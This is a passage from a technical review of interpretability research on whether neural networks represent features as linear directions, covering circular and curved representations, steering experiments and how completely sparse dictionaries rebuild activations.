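|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate dimensions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same direction, size set by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the third format worked in the two smallest networks. Their gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a simplified network in which the first symbol enters at scale 1 and each later one at 0.4 times the scale before it. Suppose the symbols A, B and C have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the network reads B, A, C. The state becomes (0.4, 1, 0.16), and the network can recover the sequence as follows:

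| Step | State | Largest entry, which the network outputs | What the network then subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1, 0.16) | B | 1 × B |
| 2 | (0.4, 0, 0.16) | A | 0.4 × A |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.16) | C | 0.16 × C |

The subtraction is possible because the network receives each output as its next input. The scales shrink fast enough that the later symbols combined never outweigh the current one. With a factor of 0.4, the later symbols add up to at most 0.67 of the current one's size. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because each output peels off a layer and exposes the next.

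No fixed direction can detect whether the second symbol is B in such a state. The state's projection onto that direction would have to be above some cut-off for the sequence ABA and below it for AAA and BAA. ABA differs from AAA only in having B instead of A at scale 0.4, so B must have a larger projection than A. ABA differs from BAA only in having A at scale 1 and B at scale 0.4 instead of the reverse, so A must have a larger projection than B, which contradicts the first requirement.

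Probing the real networks gave consistent results. In networks with 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered the full sequence only 1% of the time, and a non-linear probe that predicted all the symbols at once succeeded 4% of the time. A probe that removed one layer at a time recovered the sequence 97% of the time.

A sparse dictionary with one atom for each symbol would rebuild every state of the simplified network perfectly, and the atom for B would be active exactly when B was in the sequence. But only the strengths of the atoms would encode the order of the symbols. For example, a strength of 0.56 for B would mean that B was both second and third. This breaks Olah's rule that length represents intensity.

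A control makes the counterexample more convincing. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that received no feedback from their own outputs. With 64 dimensions, these networks still solved the task, and the intervention on pairs of neighbours worked 95% of the time. The linear test can therefore succeed in a network this small, and lack of space alone doesn't force a network to use an onion. The onion is useful only when the network reads its memory in a fixed order and can subtract as it goes. However, the scaled intervention also worked on the large networks, even though they had separate linear parts for each position, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a format is the only correct description.

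Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They suspect that similar representations could appear there, because language models fit many features into a fairly small residual stream. But they acknowledge that an onion suits reading a sequence in order or in reverse, and can't provide general storage. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it has less need to store a whole sequence in one vector. State-space models, a newer recurrent design, are a more natural place to look, and they were part of the reason Csordás and colleagues chose to study GRUs.

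### Circles for modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and others reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task had learned to place each number at an angle around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do with a standard formula:

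cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

To score a possible answer *c*, the network effectively computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The cosine is largest when *c* is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero. The network uses several circles that turn at different speeds, which makes the correct answer stand out more clearly.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained their own network on modular addition and another to judge the relative position of two US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. They expected the second network to learn each city's coordinates, and linear probes did predict the coordinates of cities that they had not been fitted on. They then kept only the part of the embeddings that carried the cosines, sines or coordinates, which meant fixing more than 90% of the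 dimensions at their average. In a separate test, they removed only that part:

| Part of the embedding kept | Accuracy on modular addition | Accuracy on city positions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97.9% |
| Only the cosines and sines, or the coordinates | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Everything else | 3.1% | 22.4% |

Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, meaning that a linear function of the activation gives a number, such as a coordinate. They contrast these with presence-coding features, where a linear classifier detects whether a property is present, such as whether the current word is "cat". Plotting several values from value-coding features against each other can show the shape of what they describe, such as a circle or a map.

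Whether modular addition counts against the strong hypothesis depends on the choice of feature, as in Othello. No single direction represents the number, but the cosine and the sine each have their own direction. The circle is a more serious problem for Olah's rule about intensity. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. Prieto and colleagues conclude that value-coding features may be an exception to mathematical linearity, even though linear probes can read them.

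### Fractals from hidden Markov models

Some values that can be read out linearly form much stranger shapes. A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a state that an observer can't see. The state changes at random with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol. The best way to predict the sequence is to track how likely each hidden state is. With three states, these probabilities are three numbers that add up to 1, so each possible combination is a point in a triangle.

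Suppose each state produces its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. After every letter, the state stays the same 80% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two with equal probability. An observer who starts with no information and sees "a" should give the next state probabilities of 0.66 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.17 for C. If the next letter is "b", the probabilities become about 0.31, 0.53 and 0.15. Each letter has its own rule for moving the point that represents these probabilities, and applying the three rules repeatedly can produce a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

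In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by hidden Markov models. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct probabilities of the hidden states, given the sequence so far. With three hidden states, these probabilities can be plotted as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal, and the linear map recovered this fractal. The network had learned to track hidden states that were not in its training data, and the probability of each state could be read along a direction.

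This fits the claim that the values a network uses are linearly accessible, but fits poorly with the idea of separate features that switch on and off. All three probabilities are above zero on every input, and adding two beliefs does not give a valid belief. A list of the three directions would describe the activations compactly but leave out the rules for updating the probabilities, which produce the fractal.

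### Circles made of separate words

The circle for modular addition exists because the network calculates with angles. Prieto and colleagues show that a circle can also appear when every feature is a direction for a single word. They kept the compress-and-rebuild design of the 2022 toy models but replaced the artificial features with ones taken from real text. Each feature represents one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and equals 1 if the word occurs in a passage and 0 otherwise.

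Words in real text are correlated, unlike most of the features in the 2022 experiments. For example, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". Interference between correlated words can help, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. In the trained networks, "Christmas" alone produced a reading of only about 0.2 instead of 1, and related words such as "December" raised it. Interference improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". A negative bias and the ReLU still suppressed most false readings when the related words appeared without "Christmas".

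The months form a circle for the same reason. If their values, relative to their averages, always followed a cosine wave around the year, then twelve directions spaced evenly around a plane, each with a squared length of 1/6, could rebuild all twelve values exactly. The month at the peak of the wave would contribute only 1/6 of its own rebuilt value, and the other eleven would contribute the remaining 5/6. Real text is messier, but Prieto and colleagues found that the months formed a circle both in the word statistics and in the network's learned directions. A linear decoder without a ReLU recovered the months with an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

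This arrangement also needs less total squared weight. Storing every word as a nearly separate direction requires about one unit per word, or 10,000 here, while exploiting correlations can bring the total down to about one per dimension. Networks therefore tend to use it when they have few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. With more dimensions, the circle disappears. In a test with twelve artificial months, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle, and networks with six to ten dimensions used pairs of opposite directions instead. In the networks trained on text, the months became almost independent of one another, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered structure.

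Prieto and colleagues conclude that finding the months or days on a circle in a language model, as other researchers have, doesn't by itself refute either the one-dimensional or the mathematical version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their evidence shows only that such circles can form when each word is a direction, since the networks' design again forces each word to be one. They also found similar circles in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, a task still far from ordinary language modelling.

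Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items a network represents on a circle occur together in the data. If they do, compression could explain the circle. If they don't, as with the numbers in modular addition, the network probably uses the circle to calculate. The check is less useful for the days of the week in a language model, because days occur together in text and the model may also need to calculate with them. The researchers leave open how to separate the two explanations in such cases.

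## Probing and intervention in language models

Researchers don't know in advance which features a language model uses, as they can with a small test network. Instead they choose a concept, fit a direction to it, and check whether the direction predicts the concept or changes what the model writes. This has worked for a wide range of concepts, which is good evidence for the weak hypothesis. The best evidence against the strong hypothesis comes from a few concepts, such as the days of the week and the length of a line of text, whose representations researchers have mapped in detail.

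### Directions that detect and steer

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, list earlier studies that found directions for the truth of a statement, the longitude of a place and the year of a person's birth. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds refusal and sentiment. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that many, but not all, concepts correspond to vectors or low-dimensional subspaces. It also reports, as perhaps its most surprising finding, that the directions that detect a concept can steer the model towards it.

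Detection and steering often go together in practice. This is surprising because the direction that best detects a feature need not be the one that best steers the model toward it, as the example of "cat" and "happy" showed. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* illustrates the same difference but does not explain why the two so often go together.

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, but not whether later layers use it. Engels and colleagues mention an example from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape in its activations, but the researchers who found the shape concluded that it plays no causal part in the model's behaviour.

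Steering shows that a model uses a representation, but it can't establish that the representation is a single direction. Steering also works on features with more than one dimension, as in the wind example.

### Concepts that steer badly

Steering works on average for many behaviours but fails on many individual prompts. Braun summarises a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues found that its reliability depends heavily on the dataset and the behaviour, and that steering did not change some behaviours at all. On some prompts the steering vector had a negligible effect or the opposite of the intended one. The vectors also worked poorly on prompts unlike those used to create them.

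Braun investigated why steering is sometimes unreliable, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, the method subtracts the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it. The average of these differences is the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the vector separated the two kinds of answer well.

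An average steering vector describes individual questions poorly when their differences disagree, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the differences from two questions about politeness are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and those from two questions about caution are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both pairs average to (1, 0), so both behaviours get the same steering vector. The cosine similarity between that vector and each difference is 0.995 for politeness but only 0.45 for caution.

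Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates the model's possibly non-linear representation of the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across datasets, which other explanations also fit. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a concept can have its own direction and still steer badly, because a direction estimated from limited examples also picks up other features that happen to occur in them. Superposition causes problems even when the estimate is perfect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, where pushing on one necessarily moves the others.

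People may also be using "caution" as a label for several unrelated variables in the model. Braun found that seven types of training prompt gave vectors pointing in distinct directions, yet all seven tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that the failures depend more on the behaviours than on the wording of the prompts, but it doesn't show that the behaviours have curved representations.

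Linear methods may also fail on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues found linear representations only for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text. If frequency is the cause, researchers who test a linear method on famous examples will overestimate how well it works on obscure ones. This matters for enumerative safety because the features it most needs to find may be rare.

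### Features that can't be split

Any two directions span a plane, so finding a feature in a plane proves nothing unless there is a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two separate ones. Engels and colleagues supplied a definition. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a list of *n* numbers to some of the possible inputs, and say that it is active on those inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

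- **Separable:** *a* and *b* are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places in a text.
- **Mixture:** on some share of the inputs *b* is zero, so the feature lies in a lower-dimensional piece, and the other inputs fall elsewhere. Their example is breeds of dog, each with its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores:

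*S* = the minimum, over all rotations, of the mutual information between *a* and *b*

*M* = the maximum, over all directions *v* and offsets *c*, of the share of active inputs with |*v* · *f* + *c*| < ε √(mean of (*v* · *f* + *c*)²)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so a high *S* means that the coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. *M* is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band. The parameter ε sets the width of the band, and Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high *S* and a low *M*.

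Seven points at the corners of a regular heptagon, one for each day of the week, score well on both measures. When the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them so. A narrow band can contain at most two of the seven corners, or 29% of the inputs if all days are equally common. By contrast, if two dog breeds lie on separate axes, a band along the poodle axis contains every text about poodles, or half of the inputs if the breeds are equally common.

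### Circles among the atoms

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features without choosing the concepts in advance. Two atoms could span a circle, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The dictionary is more likely to learn many atoms spread around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied the two scores to the result.

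In GPT-2 they formed 1,000 groups. When they plotted the rebuilt activations, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and another the years of the twentieth century. They found these three by eye and then checked their ranks. Ranked by *S* × (1 − *M*), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores moved the days and years up slightly and the months down to 105th, so the ranking is a rough guide. Autoencoders trained on Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also gave circles for days and months.

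The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation after the first. The first component measured intensity, which also set the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as a cone. This agrees with Olah's revised definition, in which a feature's strength is the length of its vector and its meaning is the vector's angle.

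### Days as angles

If the days are evenly spaced around a circle and Monday is day 0, day *k* sits at an angle of 2π*k*/7. Moving one day forward is a rotation by 2π/7, or about 51°, and moving three days forward is a rotation by 6π/7, or about 154°. The end of the week needs no special rule. Friday is day 4, at 8π/7, and adding 6π/7 gives 2π, a full turn, which is Monday.

| Day | Angle | Position | Three days later | Difference between the positions |
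|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | Thursday | (−1.90, 0.43) |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) | Friday | (−1.52, −1.22) |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) | Saturday | (0.00, −1.95) |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) | Sunday | (1.52, −1.22) |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) | Monday | (1.90, 0.43) |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) | Tuesday | (0.85, 1.76) |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) | Wednesday | (−0.85, 1.76) |

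The last column shows why the method that turned "king" into "queen" can't work here. No single vector moves every day three days forward, and the seven differences add up to zero, so averaging them to get a "three days later" direction gives the zero vector. For a given number of days, the rotation is still a linear operation, since it multiplies the position by a fixed matrix. But the matrix depends on the number of days, so a network that answers such questions by rotating has to combine the day and the number multiplicatively.

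### Changing the day

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months, and counted correct answers:

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has readable circles.

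For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's token onto a circle. They moved the point to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts, so the model had to answer from the circle alone. In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, and it usually worked better than copying only the five leading principal components. The intervention stopped working after about layer 15, where the model copies the day to the final token.

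The autoencoder's plane did nearly as well as the fitted probe. Engels and colleagues measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, averaged over all changes. At layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.58 with the fitted probe and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane, which correspond to the new answer being about 13 times and 7 times as likely as the old one. When they applied the two layer-8 probes at layer 6, the fitted probe had almost no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. They see this as a hint that the autoencoder's plane is closer to the variable the model itself uses.

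They also moved the point off the circle, testing every combination of 21 radii and 100 angles. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as it should if the angle encodes the day.

The researchers acknowledge that they found few interpretable features of this kind and don't know whether this is because such features are rare, because most have more than two dimensions, or because the clustering misses them. They also note that their definition is statistical, so it describes how activations are distributed but not how later layers use them.

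### Adding in base ten

The interventions show that the model uses the circle to identify the day in the question, but not that it finds the answer by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

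Feucht and colleagues' most direct test relies on the difference between 14 and 2. On a circle of twelve months, both are at the same point, 60° past December, so a model that had added by rotating around that circle would have lost the distinction. They copied the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary sum such as "3 + 5 =". In over 60% of cases, the model then completed the sum with the total from the question about months, such as 14, and it never answered with a month. That count includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, an error they can't fully explain. Copying from a sum into a question about months made the model name the month that matched the sum.

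The addition happens in layer 18, mostly in 28 neurons that make up about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. Probes found the calendar's circle for the input month throughout the layers, but they couldn't reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

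The base-ten method uses circles too. Each group of neurons writes the total as an angle on a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The total 14 sits at 0° on the circle with period 2, at 288° on the one with period 5, and at 144° on the one with period 10. This finding revises which circles the model is thought to calculate with, but the model still needs features of more than one dimension. Feucht and colleagues confirmed that the model uses these angles by setting them to those of another total, which shifted the model's answer to match. They had to make the radius ten times larger than normal to get a clear effect, so other parts of the activation probably carry the total as well.

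Engels and colleagues studied other models, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they found may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the two sets of interventions don't conflict, because changing the day on the circle alters the answer whether later layers rotate the circle or first convert the day into a number.

### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a curved feature in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared in October 2025. They explain how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. Such text is common on the internet, and the model has to predict when a line will end although it receives only a sequence of tokens. The researchers removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model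 usually predicted the breaks correctly.

To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a language model needs the number of characters so far on the current line. After the first layer, a linear probe predicts this number with an *R*² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would mean a typical error of about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the count on a curve, although by the usual standard the probe's accuracy is strong evidence for a single "line length" direction. They averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The curve twists through these six dimensions and looks like a helix in the leading three.

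A simplified helix shows how a linear probe can succeed on a curved representation. Suppose a count *c* has the coordinates (*c*/150, cos(2π*c*/50), sin(2π*c*/50)). Without noise, a probe that reads the first coordinate recovers every count perfectly. But the counts 42 and 45 differ by only 0.02 along that coordinate and by 0.37 around the circle. With any noise, later layers can therefore distinguish nearby counts far better by using the curve. The circle alone would confuse 42 with 92, which the first coordinate separates. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension is too few to keep the counts distinct, that a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful, and that a rippling curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise.

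The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When the researchers removed the curve's subspace, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for other character counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

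To decide whether a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying one by a learned matrix and taking the dot product with the other. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrix rotates one curve relative to the other, so that the curves align when a particular number of characters remains.

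As a simplified example, put the count and the width on circles at 2° per character. With 42 of 50 characters used, the count is at 84° and the width at 100°. A head that rotates the count forward by 2δ degrees gives a score of cos(2(*r* − δ)), where *r* is the number of characters remaining, and this is largest when *r* equals δ. Here are the scores of two such heads, one with δ = 5 and one with δ = 25:

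| Characters remaining | Score with δ = 5 | Score with δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.695 |
| 8 | 0.995 | 0.829 |
| 20 | 0.866 | 0.985 |

The head with δ = 5 can't distinguish 2 from 8, because both are three characters away from 5, but the head with δ = 25 can. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise combines several heads with different offsets to get a precise estimate.

In the last step, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so the final decision is linear even though the character count is represented along a curve. For example, if 8 characters remain and the next word needs 9, the dot product of (8, 9) with (−1, 1) is 9 − 8 = 1, and a positive result means the word doesn't fit. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum,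 17, which is the same when 9 characters remain and the word needs 8.

### Two descriptions of one curve

Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary with 10 million atoms to find the counting mechanism. Ten of the atoms responded to the position in the line. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. Two atoms were active together at most counts. Rebuilding the 150 averages from these ten atoms alone closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks at the atoms, much as short straight pieces can approximate a bend.

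The same mechanism can therefore be described in terms of the manifold or in terms of atoms. On the manifold, the count is a position along the curve, and comparing it with the line width is a rotation. In terms of atoms, the count depends on which of the ten are active and how strongly, and the comparison is a large set of interactions between atoms. If the width also had ten atoms, there could be up to 100 pairs to track. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden of breaking a model into small pieces a "complexity tax".

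The researchers nevertheless found the curve by using the dictionary. They had first tried probing and patching without it and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't store cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width. They could then describe the curve's geometry because people know what a character count is and can sort the activations by it. It is unclear how anyone would find such a curve for concepts without an obvious numerical scale.

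### Steering along a curve

If a variable lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values leaves the curve. For example, if the days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22). This point has the correct angle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only 0.22 from the centre, while the days themselves are at distance 1.

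*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering activations along straight paths with steering them along a fitted curve. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about days, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Steering along this curve from one day to another made the model's answer pass through the days in between, in order. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

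They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far each steered path strayed from it. The lower the score, the more the steered outputs resembled outputs that the model produces without interference. In a separate test, they checked whether the distance between two activations predicts how different the corresponding outputs are (a correlation of 1 is perfect):

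| Task | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight paths strayed about 2.8 times as far on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for the activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. For days, the path they found matched the activation curve with an *R*² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. They conclude that researchers who steer models should look for the right geometry and not just the right direction.

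The straight and curved paths start and end at the same points, so the curve's advantage is in the intermediate values. Adding one vector is enough to change Monday to Thursday. The curve matters for moving a quantity by a controlled amount, such as raising an age a little at a time.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that points on the curve between the averages for the seven days are also meaningful in the model. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Olah proposed this kind of continuity as a sign that several directions belong to one feature.

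Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model behaves as if there were seven separate states. They reproduced the shifts, but the largest was about 6°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring's plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but in a different direction from the ring.

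Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations at angles between the days either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed at the angle of one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the ring. At an even split between the two days, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than for a definite day. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text, differences in context shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring, and after correcting for this shift the activations fell into seven clusters.

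These results also limit how far we can generalise from the findings of Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the model's response changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They take this as evidence that the model's activations rarely fall between days, though they acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands why sensitivity varies this way. Days are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

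Seven separate spokes challenge the linear representation hypothesis much less than a continuous ring does. Each spoke is a direction whose length represents confidence, so the ring could be seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, like the circles of words that Prieto and colleagues produced in small networks. Engels and colleagues' exact definition would class the ring as a mixture, because the spoke for Monday is a one-dimensional piece that contains a seventh of the inputs. The ring looks irreducible only on their graded scores.

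### Which version the evidence refutes

Smith's strong hypothesis covers all features or the vast majority. The days of the week are no longer a clear counterexample to "all". The circles that Llama uses for addition and the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better ones, because the models calculate with positions on them. A defender can count the cosine and sine of each circle as two separate features, but neither means much alone. On the circle with period 10, for example, the totals 14 and 16 sit at 144° and 216°, which have the same cosine, −0.81. This defence therefore gives up the monosemanticity assumption, on which a readable catalogue depends. For the character count, the defender can point to the ten atoms, which do have clear meanings. A critic can reply that the rotation acts on the whole curve, and a list of ten atoms does not describe that rotation.

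No one has counted how many features are linear, so the claim that "the vast majority" are is unconfirmed. The known curved features mostly represent quantities with a natural order, which are also the easiest to look for. They were found in small open models and one older Claude model, so they don't show how common curved features are in current systems.

Olah's revised definition, which requires a feature's meaning to stay the same as its vector grows, fits the evidence much better. When Engels and colleagues varied the radius in Mistral, the day the model gave depended mainly on the angle. Llama's answers followed the angle even when Feucht and colleagues made the radius ten times larger. Gurnee and colleagues likewise treat the length of the count's vector as the model's confidence in the count.

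Olah's other requirement, that features add, has less support. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how language models represent beliefs about numbers, which vary in mean (μ) and spread (σ). The representations form a surface in activation space, and adding the curve for μ to the curve for σ does not reproduce it. If μ and σ are separate features, this violates the requirement that features add. If they form one two-dimensional feature, the requirement doesn't apply within it, and the result is consistent with the revised hypothesis. The experiments covered only numerical prompts.

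## What sparse dictionaries recover and what they miss

Researchers found the circles and curves in the previous section by studying concepts they had chosen in advance. A sparse dictionary should find features without anyone choosing concepts first, and the plan to list every feature in a model depends on how complete the dictionary's list is. Researchers have measured how much of an activation dictionaries fail to reconstruct and tested whether the atoms are units that the network itself uses.

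### How much a dictionary rebuilds

The most common measure compares the reconstruction error with the natural spread of the activations. If *x* is an activation, *x̂* the dictionary's copy and *x̄* the average activation, then:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of |*x* − *x̂*|²) / (mean of |*x* − *x̄*|²)

A dictionary that always returned the average activation would score 0%, and a perfect copy would score 100%. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained 25 dictionaries on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. Four of the encoder designs allow a fixed number of active atoms. With 32,768 atoms, they scored as follows:

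| Design | 64 active atoms | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 85.2% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| BatchTopK (shares the limit across a batch of activations) | 85.8% | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| JumpReLU | 84.1% | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Matryoshka (nested groups of atoms) | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

Allowing four times as many active atoms raised the score by one to three points. Doubling the dictionary's size changed it by about one point in either direction, but every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens, and the larger ones may have needed more. The best of these designs reached 88.7%. One ReLU dictionary reached 96.1%, but that figure is hard to interpret without a count of its active atoms. Its sparsity penalty was stronger than those of two equally large dictionaries that scored much lower, whereas a stronger penalty should lower the score.

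Variance explained weights each direction by its variance, regardless of how much it affects the model's output. If activations vary along two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, a dictionary that misses the smaller one completely still explains 90% of the variance, even if that direction determines the model's answer. How much variance a dictionary needs to explain therefore depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the variance explained fell to about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy.

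A more direct test puts the dictionary's copy back into the network and measures how much worse the network predicts the next token. The measure is the loss, the average of −log(the probability that the model gave the correct token), so lower is better. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 8.0 when researchers blank out a layer, but only to 2.3 when they insert the copy. The dictionary then recovers (8.0 − 2.3)/(8.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss. Blanking out a layer damages the model so much that almost any sensible copy gets a high percentage. Even here, the 0.3 increase in loss means that the model's probability for the correct token is typically 26% lower.

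In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a more demanding way to measure what a dictionary misses. A model's loss falls predictably with training compute, so the rise in loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the model's activations can be expressed as an equivalent cut in compute. They reported that GPT-4, run with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million atoms, performed roughly like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

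### Features too rare to find

One reason for the gap may be that models have a very large number of features that are each very rare. In notes from Anthropic, Olah pointed out that a dictionary of 13 million atoms covered some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model knew individual coffee shops. He also noted that Claude knows who he is, but the dictionary was far from having an atom for him. Memorised passages could be another source of such features. Olah called all of these the dark matter of neural networks and thought they might be the vast majority of features, though less important because they seldom matter.

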